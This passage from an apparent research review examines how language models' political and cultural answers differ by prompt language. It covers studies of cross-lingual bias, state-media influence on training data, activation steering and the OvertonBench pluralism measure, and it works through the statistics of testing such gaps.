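Two other studies found that language matters much less. For *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) wrote thousands of sentences with a gap for the name of a politician, country or company. Each sentence contained enough information to determine the right label. For example, if a country's funding claims "collapsed when partners requested verification", a model should label the country as not credible, whether it is Sweden or Algeria. The researchers tested 16 models in three languages, filling the gaps with different names and recording how the labels changed.

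Models favored the same names in English, Chinese and Russian. They preferred left-wing politicians to right-wing ones and rich Western countries to poorer ones. The bias was strongest in English, averaging 0.203 standard deviations, compared with 0.085 in Chinese and 0.088 in Russian. Russia scored slightly worse in Russian than in English.

In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) gave four models a neutral description of a historical event and two countries' accounts of it. Each model could choose either account, call both wrong or call both equally correct. When they translated the prompts from English into Russian, French and Chinese, they saw "only marginal differences".

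### What may explain the conflict

The most plausible explanation for the different results is that some studies made the model supply more of the content than others. A model that has to describe a politician or write a report from a bare title must choose which facts and arguments to include, and it may draw them from its training text in the language of the prompt. Buyl and colleagues tested models this way, as did Lim and Röttger, and Alali and colleagues asked translated questions without supplying arguments. In the two studies that found little effect, the prompt already contained the evidence or both sides' accounts, so the model had less to add.

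If this is right, language should matter more when someone asks an open question than when they paste in an article and ask for a verdict. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. A researcher could ask the same question in two languages, with and without both sides' arguments attached, and check whether the gap between the answers is smaller when the arguments are included.

Averages can also hide changes. Salnikov and colleagues had 14 events involving the United States and China. The number for which each model preferred the American account was:

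| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11 | 8 |
| GigaChat-Max (Russia) | 10 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | 7 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 4 | 6 |
| All four | 29 of 56 | 28 of 56 |

The total barely changes, but two models shifted away from the American account and two shifted toward it. With so few events, each shift could easily be chance. The researchers also report that models seldom changed position when the language changed, though GPT-4o-mini must have done so on at least three of these 14 events. There is too little data to tell whether the models' positions are stable or their changes cancel out.

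The choice of topics matters too. Alali and colleagues included many disputes in which each side has its own language and its own version of events. Elbouanani and colleagues averaged over hundreds of politicians and companies, most of whom are not the subject of such a dispute. Both results could be correct, because a model might favor Sweden over Algeria in every language and still answer questions about the Aegean differently depending on the language.

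### Where the differences come from

The simplest reason an answer changes with the language of the question is that people who write in different languages say different things. Turkish and Greek writing about the Aegean mostly defends the writer's own country, so a model that relies on Turkish text when asked in Turkish will tend to repeat Turkey's position. Aya, one of the models that Elbouanani and colleagues tested, fits this account. Its developers trained it on data translated from English, and its biases were as strong as those in English and more alike across languages than those of other multilingual models.

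Governments can add to the difference by controlling what people publish. Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this influence through six linked studies in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). They began with China, searching the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset, for long passages that matched articles scripted by the government or distributed by an official app. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning particular political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so filtering out those sites would miss most of the material.

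To test whether the material found in the dataset changes what models write, the researchers gave Llama 2, a model with little Chinese in its training, extra training on scripted news, on other state-controlled news about similar events, or on ordinary Chinese web text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, Llama 2 gave answers in Chinese that a judge model rated more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the version with the most training on scripted news answered that China is a democracy. The effect spread most to traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with the simplified Chinese of the articles.

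Commercial models showed the same pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions about China's leaders and institutions without knowing which answers came from Chinese prompts. They picked the Chinese-prompted answer as more favorable to the government 75.3% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they picked it about half the time, as expected by chance. The effect was larger in bigger models. A judge model rated the Chinese-prompted answer more favorable in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o.

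The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. Waight and colleagues asked models about each country's government and institutions in that language and in English. Where the press was less free, the local-language answer was more likely to be the more favorable one. Where the press was freest, the two answers were about equally favorable, or the local-language answer was slightly more critical. The pattern held when the researchers replaced English with Chinese or Spanish, and when they repeated the test on newer models.

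This last result is a correlation, and countries with an unfree press differ from others in many ways. People there may write more kindly about their leaders out of patriotism or fear, without the state scripting what they write. The training experiment makes state influence more plausible, and the researchers repeated it with Llama 3.1. But they used only small open models, and companies don't publish enough about their own training to show how closely the experiment resembles it. The comparisons also record only which answer was more favorable, so an 84% result could come from large differences or from a consistent difference of a few words.

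State media can't explain all the differences between languages, either. On the political compass, Zulu, Xhosa and Tsonga had the most authoritarian or right-leaning scores, although most of their speakers live in South Africa, which has a fairly free press. Persian had one of the most libertarian or left-leaning scores, despite Iran's censorship. This doesn't contradict Waight and colleagues, because the compass measures general attitudes, not support for a government. But it suggests another cause in smaller languages. A model that is poor at Zulu may agree with any statement it is given, and a test that scores agreement could record that as a political leaning.

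Developers may also do less to shape a model's behavior in smaller languages. Anthropic suggests that training Claude to express consistent values may work better where data is abundant, but has not established this. The evidence from other models is indirect. Elbouanani and colleagues found that models tuned to follow instructions varied less between languages than untuned ones, which suggests that tuning evens out some differences. It doesn't remove them all, since Waight and colleagues followed each round of extra training with standard tuning in English and the slant in Chinese remained.

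Some apparent effects of language may be translation errors. Alali and colleagues machine-translated their prompts. The English question about Ukraine asks which side is justified, but the published Russian version omits "justified" and asks, roughly, which side acted in the conflict. The mistake probably had little effect, because eight of the nine models held the same position on this question throughout, but on a more evenly balanced question it could have produced a false difference between languages.

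The compass study has a similar puzzle. Its published instructions for the language coded "tk", the standard code for Turkmen, are in Turkish, which appears separately in the results as "tr". The two have scores of 0.8 and −1.1. If both sets of statements were in Turkish, language can't explain the gap in scores. If the "tk" statements were in Turkmen, the model received statements in one language and instructions in another.

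### Whether a local language brings local values

Some designers might welcome answers that differ by language, hoping that a question in Turkish would bring out the values of people in Turkey. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) tested this with ten models and 63 questions from the World Values Survey and a similar questionnaire. Native speakers corrected the translations into ten languages other than English. The researchers asked each question with and without an instruction to answer from a particular country's perspective, to compare the effect of the language with that of naming the country.

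Changing the language of the question and naming a culture in the prompt both changed the models' answers, but naming the culture brought them closer to the answers of people in that country. Doing both worked no better than naming the culture in English. Whatever the prompt, the models stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Their answers were fairly neutral on most topics and progressive on some, such as social tolerance. Durmus and colleagues had found a similar result about language with one model in 2023.

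An assistant that needs to report what Turks think should look for Turkish opinion explicitly, whatever language the user writes in. If it relies on the language of the question instead, its answers to Turkish speakers will probably reflect much the same values as its answers to everyone else, along with any slant in the Turkish text.

Even a close match with a country's surveys is not always a good sign. Where the state controls the press, the official version of events shapes both the text that models learn from and what people tell pollsters. A model that repeats the government's line in the local language could therefore score well on similarity to public opinion. Surveys of values can't show whether a model reflects what people believe or what their government tells them to believe. To detect a model that repeats the government's line, a tester needs to ask questions with a factual answer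 that the government denies, such as whether a particular massacre took place.

### A test that separates language, location and chance

Suppose a tester wants to know whether an assistant presents both sides less often in Arabic than in English. A suitable question is whether the government should subsidize basic foods, which people argue about in many countries. The tester asks it 50 times under each of several conditions, in a new conversation each time, and counts the answers that present both the case for subsidies and the case against. The results might be:

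| Language | Location the user states | Answers with both sides, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| English | None | 46 |
| English, repeated | None | 45 |
| English | Egypt | 44 |
| Arabic | None | 38 |
| Arabic | Egypt | 37 |
| Arabic | Canada | 39 |

The two identical English conditions differ by one answer, which gives a first estimate of how much results vary by chance. Mentioning Egypt changes the count by two in English and by one in Arabic. Switching from English to Arabic changes it by eight when the user gives no location and by seven when the user lives in Egypt. The language therefore seems to cause the fault, and a user in Canada who writes in Arabic gets it too. If the count had stayed near 46 in Arabic without a location and dropped only when the user mentioned Egypt, the tester would look for a problem with how the assistant treats Egyptians.

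A test without the Egyptian conditions could not separate the effect of language from the effect of location, because a model may guess from Arabic that the user lives in an Arab country. Even the full test can't rule out that guess when no location is given, so the Canadian condition is useful. The tester should also have two native speakers translate the question independently. If the results for their two versions differ as much as the results for Arabic and English, the wording is a more likely cause than the language.

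Graders can add their own bias, particularly if the grader is a model that reads English better than Arabic. One solution is to translate all the answers into one language and have people grade them without knowing which condition each came from, as Waight and colleagues did. Translation can soften strong language, so Arabic speakers should also grade a sample of the originals. Refusals should be counted separately from one-sided answers, because the two would lower the score equally but need different fixes.

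The main comparison is 46 of 50 against 38 of 50, or 92% against 76%, a gap of 16 points. To judge whether chance could produce it, the tester can calculate

*z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )*

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the two shares, *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers of runs, and *p* is the share in both sets combined. Here *p* is 84 out of 100, or 0.84. The bottom of the fraction is √(0.84 × 0.16 × 0.04), about 0.073, so *z* is 0.16 / 0.073, or about 2.2. If the language made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up about 3% of the time. That passes the usual 5% standard, though only just. Fisher's exact test, which is more cautious with small counts, gives 5.4%.

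The result looks weaker if Arabic is one of 20 languages that the tester compares with English. With a 5% standard for each comparison, about one of the 20 languages would fail by chance even if the assistant treated them all alike. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by 20 and requires each comparison to reach 0.25%. That takes a *z* of about 3.0, so the result's 2.2 falls well short. Comparing every language with every other would require an even stricter threshold, since 21 languages make 210 pairs.

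Failing this stricter test doesn't show that the assistant treats Arabic speakers equally, because 50 runs per language are too few to tell. If the shares stayed at 92% and 76% with 100 runs per language, *z* would rise to about 3.1 and the gap would pass the test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size among 20 comparisons, the tester would need about 155 runs per language. The tester could use fewer runs overall by running all 20 languages 50 times each, then retesting only the few with the largest gaps, using new runs and correcting for the smaller number of comparisons.

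Repeating the same question shows only how the assistant handles that question. To say anything about Arabic in general, the tester needs many questions and should compare the two languages on each one. Suppose 50 different questions gave the same totals of 46 and 38, with 36 getting both sides in both languages, ten only in English, two only in Arabic and two in neither. Only the 12 questions on which the languages differed provide evidence that one language gets both sides more often. If language made no difference, a split at least as uneven as ten to two would happen about 4% of the time.

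In a very large test, with thousands of answers per language, a gap of one point can be statistically significant but make no difference to a reader. The tester should decide beforehand how large a gap would be worth fixing, perhaps five points, and report the size of each gap with its margin of error. It also helps to record which side the incomplete answers left out, because twelve Arabic answers that all omitted the case against subsidies would be worse than twelve that omitted each side about equally often.

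### Evening out the answers

A developer could remove the gap between languages by translating every question into English, answering it there and translating the answer back. Waight and colleagues point out that this would hide the influence of state media on the model without removing it. It would also give everyone whatever slant the English text has. In Elbouanani and colleagues' tests, that slant was more than twice as strong as the one in Chinese or Russian.

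Nadeem and colleagues tried changing what happens inside the model instead. As a model processes text, it represents it as long lists of numbers, called *activations*. *Steering* means adding to or subtracting from those numbers while the model writes. The researchers' method, Cross-Lingual Alignment Steering, works in four steps:

1. Give the model pairs of statements from opposite ends of the political compass and record the activations.
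2. Rotate the activations for each language so that the same political idea has a similar representation as in English.
3. Work out the average direction from politically biased activations to neutral ones, across all the languages.
4. Push the activations in that direction as the model writes each word.

The strength of the push is *γ = γ_max(1 − u)*, where *γ_max* is the maximum strength and *u* is the model's uncertainty about the next word, from 0 to 1. The push is strongest when the model is certain of the next word and falls to zero when every word is equally likely. This is meant to correct firm positions and leave balanced ones alone. But grammar alone can make a word certain, and the researchers acknowledge that confidence may not reflect political conviction.

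Steering narrowed the gap between Portuguese and Zulu from 5.1 points to 1.7, though Zulu still had the highest score and Portuguese the lowest. The number of languages with a clear leaning fell from 14 to seven. Scores moved toward zero by a similar proportion in every language, between 55% and 70%, so steering seems to have weakened the model's opinions across all languages more than it corrected problems in particular ones.

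A score near zero also doesn't mean that the model gives a fair account of both sides, since a vague or evasive reply could score the same. The researchers checked quality with automatic measures of length, coherence and variety of vocabulary, none of which would detect a missing argument. They used models with about 7 billion parameters, far smaller than those behind the leading assistants, and used the same political compass to derive the steering and to measure its success. They note that using English as the reference may also carry over English-language assumptions.

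The aim is open to question, because some differences between languages are worth having. A Japanese answer should use Japanese forms of politeness, and an answer in Estonian can reasonably start with Estonian law, since most people who write in Estonian live in Estonia. Anthropic doesn't yet know how much of the variation in Claude's replies is desirable, and suggests asking the people who speak each language. Their wishes should carry a lot of weight on warmth and formality, but less on which facts an answer includes, because a majority of a language's speakers might prefer not to read about a massacre that their government denies.

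A designer can therefore treat language like the user's country, letting it change an answer's tone and examples but not its substance or the assistant's readiness to answer. This is hard when tone affects substance. If Claude warmly tells a Hindi speaker that an argument for food subsidies is good, but tells a Russian speaker that the same argument ignores the cost, only the Russian speaker has learned what opponents would say. The Hindi reply can stay just as warm as long as it mentions the cost.

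## Measuring how much of each country's range an answer covers

Counting the answers that give both sides works for a question with two sides, such as whether to subsidize food. But many contested questions have five or six positions, and someone who holds one of the others may not find it in an answer that gives only the usual two. A finer measure is to ask people who hold each position whether an answer represents them. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind, OvertonBench, built with American participants.

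### How OvertonBench works

The researchers recruited 1,208 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and matched them to the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person worked on three of 60 questions, so about 60 people considered each question. The procedure had five steps:

1. Participants wrote their own view in 75 to 300 characters.
2. They read answers from eight models and rated how well each one represented their perspective, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully").
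3. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other people.
4. An algorithm grouped the people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint.
5. An answer covered a viewpoint if that group's average rating of it was at least 4.

Because the groups come from votes, participants largely decide for themselves which opinions belong together. The groups were fairly coherent. Of the statements they voted on, participants approved of 85% of those from their own group and 49% of those from other groups.

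For a question *x* with a set of viewpoints *W(x)*, the score of a model *M* is

*Coverage(M, x) = viewpoints in W(x) that M's answer covers / all viewpoints in W(x)*

*OvertonScore(M) = the average of Coverage(M, x) over all the questions*

A weighted version counts each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it. In an example from Poole-Dayan and colleagues, 49 people wanted strict limits on carbon emissions, eight wanted companies to be free to emit, and three wanted a balance. OpenAI's o4-mini satisfied only the 49, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick satisfied only the three. Both scored 0.33 for covering one of the three viewpoints, but o4-mini's weighted score was 0.82 and Llama 4 Maverick's was 0.05.

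After adjusting for how hard each question was, scores across all 60 questions ranged from 0.35 for Google's Gemma 3 to just over 0.41 for DeepSeek V3. Only Gemma's score differed reliably from the average. On the weighted version of the score, a hypothetical model that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have scored 0.52, which is higher than the scores of seven of the eight real models. The models therefore often failed to satisfy even the largest group.

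The maximum score is 1.0, but nobody knows whether a single answer can reach it, because someone who reads their own view alongside four others may feel only partly represented. The score was only 0.69 even when a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the eight models covered it. A tester could find the highest realistic score by asking skilled writers for their best answer and having participants rate it along with the models' answers.

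A bigger problem is that a group of one person can count as a separate viewpoint. On the death penalty, the algorithm found nine groups. DeepSeek R1 covered four and scored 0.44, while GPT-4.1 covered three and scored 0.33. But the published weights imply that R1's four groups had one member each, while GPT-4.1's three groups had about 25 members in total. An inclusion threshold of 5% would remove groups of three people or fewer, reducing R1's score on this question to zero.

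### What a US sample settles in advance

Fifteen of the questions come from an earlier study of political slant and cover American disputes such as defunding the police and student loan debt. The other 45 come from PRISM, a collection of questions and ratings from people in 75 countries. Some of these would work almost anywhere, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age, but others would not, such as whether it is rude to block someone on Facebook for loving Trump. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) notes that over 40% of PRISM's participants came from the US and Britain.

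The choice of questions changes which model scores best. On the 15 political questions, o4-mini scored highest and DeepSeek V3 lowest, but on the other 45, DeepSeek V3 scored highest and o4-mini second lowest. If switching topics within one country can change the ranking this much, an American ranking is a poor guide to how the same models would do on Brazilian questions.

The sample also limits which viewpoints the test can find. Participants vote only on statements that other Americans wrote, plus a few starting statements from an earlier American study or a model imitating its participants. If 1% of Americans hold a view, there is a 55% chance that none of the 60 people answering a question hold it, even if most people in another country hold it. In that case, omitting the view does not lower an answer's score.

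A rating of 4 may not mean the same thing everywhere. Survey researchers have found that people in some countries are more likely than others to choose the ends of a scale, and that some respondents give high marks out of politeness. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried cutoffs from 3.6 to 4.0, and the top three models stayed the same. That supports comparing models within the United States, but comparisons between countries depend on the scores themselves, which a small difference in rating habits could change considerably.

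### Repeating the study in several countries

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, reviewed 70 works available by mid-October 2026. Only four met their criteria for studying Overton pluralism against a defined group of people, and none of the four did so country by country. Wu and Bodhwani propose giving the same question to several well-sampled groups and recording which views each group finds relevant or defensible. A multi-country OvertonBench could work as follows:

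1. Take half the questions from a shared list and half from each country's own debates.
2. Recruit a national sample in each country, with about 300 people per question, and let them read and write in their own language.
3. Find the viewpoints in each country separately, then have people vote on translated statements from the other countries to see which viewpoints recur.
4. Show every sample the same default answer in translation, along with the answer the assistant gives when a user names that country.
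5. Ask everyone to rate a few fixed examples, such as an invented person's opinion and an answer that half represents it, to see how each country uses the scale.

With 300 people per question, a view that 5% hold would have about 15 supporters in the sample instead of three. If each person takes three questions, 20 questions require 2,000 people per country. The third step also catches views that people hold but nobody wrote down.

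Work on this scale is possible. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), the polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Professional translators prepared the prompts and answers.

### One answer scored in two countries

An answer that covers two of the five viewpoints in country A and one of the four in country B scores 0.40 in A and 0.25 in B. A developer who wants a single figure could average the two scores, report the lower one, or pool all the viewpoints and count how many the answer covers. The table compares the original answer with three revisions that each cover two more viewpoints, assuming the countries share no viewpoints.

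| Answer | Country A | Country B | Average | Worst country | Pooled set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 3 of 9 (0.33) |
| Two more from A | 4 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 5 of 9 (0.56) |
| Two more from B | 2 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 5 of 9 (0.56) |
| One more from each | 3 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 5 of 9 (0.56) |

The pooled score is the same for all three revisions, so it gives a developer no reason to care which country gains. It also gives more weight to a country whose people hold a larger number of distinct views. The average weights each country equally, so covering one more viewpoint raises it slightly more in a country with fewer viewpoints. A large gain in A can still make up for no gain in B. Until B overtakes A, the worst-country score rises only when B improves.

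If A and B share two viewpoints, there are seven distinct viewpoints in all. Covering one more shared viewpoint raises the score in both countries, so it adds 0.23 to the average but only 0.14 to the pooled score. The average therefore gives more weight to views held in many countries, while the pooled score counts local and widespread views equally. Pooling also needs a rule for cases where only one country's raters consider a shared view covered. For example, Japanese and American supporters of the death penalty may give different reasons for it, and an answer could satisfy only one group.

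Chance affects the worst-country score more than the others. B has four viewpoints, so its score would double to 0.50 if one group's average rating rose from 3.9 to 4.0. Among 50 countries, the one with the lowest score may simply have had the unluckiest sample.

Wu and Bodhwani argue that no averaging rule suits every purpose. A designer evaluating a default answer that everyone receives should publish each country's score with its margin of error, and investigate the lowest scores before trusting the average. When the user has named a country, that country's score matters most.

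### Views a model omits and views it won't argue for

An answer can omit a viewpoint because the model won't express it or doesn't bring it up unprompted. In *POW*, a study of "Political Overton Windows", Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025) tested what models will write when told to take a side. They assigned each model eight extreme political roles, such as an economic left-wing authoritarian, and asked for short essays on the propositions of the Political Compass. GPT-3.5 Turbo then judged whether each essay agreed with the proposition, disagreed, stayed neutral or refused. Its labels matched human judgments about 90% of the time in a check on 248 essays.

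The positions a model reached in these roles outline its window, which the researchers measured as a share of the whole compass. Windows ranged from 0.3% for Claude 2.1 to 67.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Most models would not argue for strongly authoritarian positions, or for economically right-wing and socially liberal ones. Gemini's default position was still well to the left and socially liberal, so a wide window doesn't mean ordinary users see a wide range.

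DeepSeek R1 had one of the smallest windows, at 1.3%, but the second-highest score on OvertonBench. The two studies may have used different versions of R1, since Azzopardi and Moshfeghi ran open models on their own computers. Either way, the results are compatible, because a model can describe several opinions in one answer and yet refuse to write an essay as a committed supporter of any of them.

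A designer can use the second test to learn why an answer scores badly on the first. If an assistant omits the Japanese case for executions but explains it well when asked, better instructions for default answers may be enough. If it refuses even when asked, the developer probably has to change the model's training or its rules. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi call their windows "descriptive, not prescriptive", so a larger window isn't necessarily better.

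### Who the raters are

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible replies to each prompt. About a third lived in the United States, which leaves an average of fewer than 40 people in each of the other countries, so a view held by 5% of such a group would have about two supporters. Participants had to be able to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. In Japan or Mexico, that requirement excludes much of the public and probably favors people with more education and more contact with American media.

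OpenAI acknowledges this selection bias. It also focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research. That is sensible for a company seeking rule changes that most people would accept, but a study of the reasonable range needs to start with the disagreements.

Newer panels improve on parts of this. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that gathers public views on AI, held six online dialogues in 2025 with more than 10,000 people in over 70 countries, according to its *Democracy and AI*. That averages about 1,700 people per dialogue, or about 24 per country if spread evenly over 70 countries. A dialogue of that size is large enough to find worries that people share around the world, but 24 people are too few to map a country's opinions. The organization planned to follow the same people over time and to add countries in the Global South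 in 2026.

The YouGov samples are much better for studying individual countries, but they cover only five. Zhang and colleagues also found a problem that no sample of raters can fix, because raters can choose only among the answers they see. When models each produced four answers to a prompt in the usual way, only 15% of the sets, on average, included one that reflected traditional values. Asking a model for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%. Testers who use a model to write starting statements for a new country should also ask it for diverse values, or have local people write the statements.

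In some countries, testers may struggle to find enough raters. Agarwal and colleagues had people in India, Brazil and Japan judge their models' answers, but the recruitment platform Prolific had too few participants in Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They asked raters which of two answers was "more typical of values commonly held" in their country. That question identifies the center of national opinion, so an answer could do well while leaving out every minority.

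### Whether an AI grader can replace national raters

Human studies are slow and expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict participants' ratings on the 15 political questions. They replaced the human ratings of one model with predictions, recalculated the scores, and repeated this for each of the eight models. The resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.88 with the human ranking, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

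That figure overstates the grader's accuracy, because the other seven models kept their human ratings each time and most of the ranking could hardly change. Comparing all eight predicted scores directly with the human ones gives a rank correlation of only about 0.26. The correlation is low mainly because of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which human raters ranked seventh and Gemini ranked first. Without Claude, it is about 0.68. The researchers recommend using the automated version to narrow down candidate models before a human study, but it could mislead even for that purpose.

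The grader also relied heavily on data from real people. To predict a participant's rating of an answer, it used what the participant had written and their ratings of the other seven answers. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points, compared with 0.70 for averaging those seven ratings. In a small pilot, Gemini's average error was 1.38 points when it had only a person's age, sex, ethnicity and politics, and about 0.6 when it had the person's other ratings. In a country with no human raters, a grader would have only the demographic and political information.

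Simulating the missing raters could inflate the scores. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) compared simulated respondents with real survey data from 30 European countries. The models captured almost nothing about individuals' views, and averaging real data from neighboring countries predicted national opinion better than the models did. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that simulated answers vary much less than people's do. A simulated panel would therefore tend to produce fewer viewpoints than a real one. If real people hold five viewpoints and the simulation produces only two of them, an answer that covers those two scores 1.0 instead of 0.40.

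Graders do better when a question has a known answer. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), AI graders agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, though agreement was lower for Swahili than for Catalan or Belarusian. But individual graders rejected 25% to 29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one. Similar errors would be serious in a test of viewpoints, where the grader has to recognize positions it might not expect.

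On cultural judgments, AI graders agree with some communities more than others. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) compared AI graders with people from five African communities who had rated AI-generated stories. Four of the graders had correlations of 0.67 to 0.80 with Hausa raters, but 0.26 to 0.33 with Xhosa raters. The Xhosa raters agreed with one another moderately well, so disagreement among them doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. As *Jury Duty* (2026) points out, a grader's agreement with human raters in general doesn't establish whose judgments it approximates, and developers who train on its grades can pass its cultural leaning to the next model.

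As in tests of national parties, a tester should check an AI grader against local people before relying on it. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* describes a useful check, in which a model is given a group's real answers to some questions and predicts how the group's answers to another question are spread. For OvertonBench, the grader's errors should be small for every viewpoint, including the least common.

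### Whether full coverage rewards indefensible views

OvertonBench counts whatever viewpoints its participants hold, without checking whether those viewpoints are reasonable. On a question about gay conversion therapy, Claude 3.7 Sonnet satisfied groups containing 82% of participants but scored 0.15, because it covered two of 13 viewpoints. The published weights imply that the other 11 groups had one member each. To raise its score, the model would have to satisfy more of those 11 people, whatever they believe.

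A minimum group size would solve that problem, but not the harder one of an indefensible view that many people hold. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting coverage together with *validity*, the share of an answer's views that people support or consider defensible. This stops a model from raising its score by inventing positions. But if most people in a country want to take the vote away from a minority, an answer that presents this as a reasonable option can score higher on both measures.

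The designer therefore has to apply a standard of reasons and rights before calculating the score. For a popular view that fails the standard, the tester can instead give credit if the people who hold the view think the answer describes it accurately.

Developers can easily inflate their own models' scores by excluding views. If a tester excludes one of the three viewpoints that the answer missed in country B, the score there rises from 0.25 to 0.33 although the answer hasn't changed. Testers should choose the exclusions before they see any model's answers, with help from local people, including members of the minorities affected. They should also publish the exclusions and report the score with and without them.

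Correct facts can lower the score too. Someone who believes that executions deter murder may feel poorly represented by an answer that gives the moral case for the death penalty and then reports that research has cast doubt on deterrence. A developer could raise the score by deleting the mention of the research. To avoid rewarding this, a tester should check the facts separately and ask raters whether the answer gives their reasons fairly, even if it later disputes one of them.
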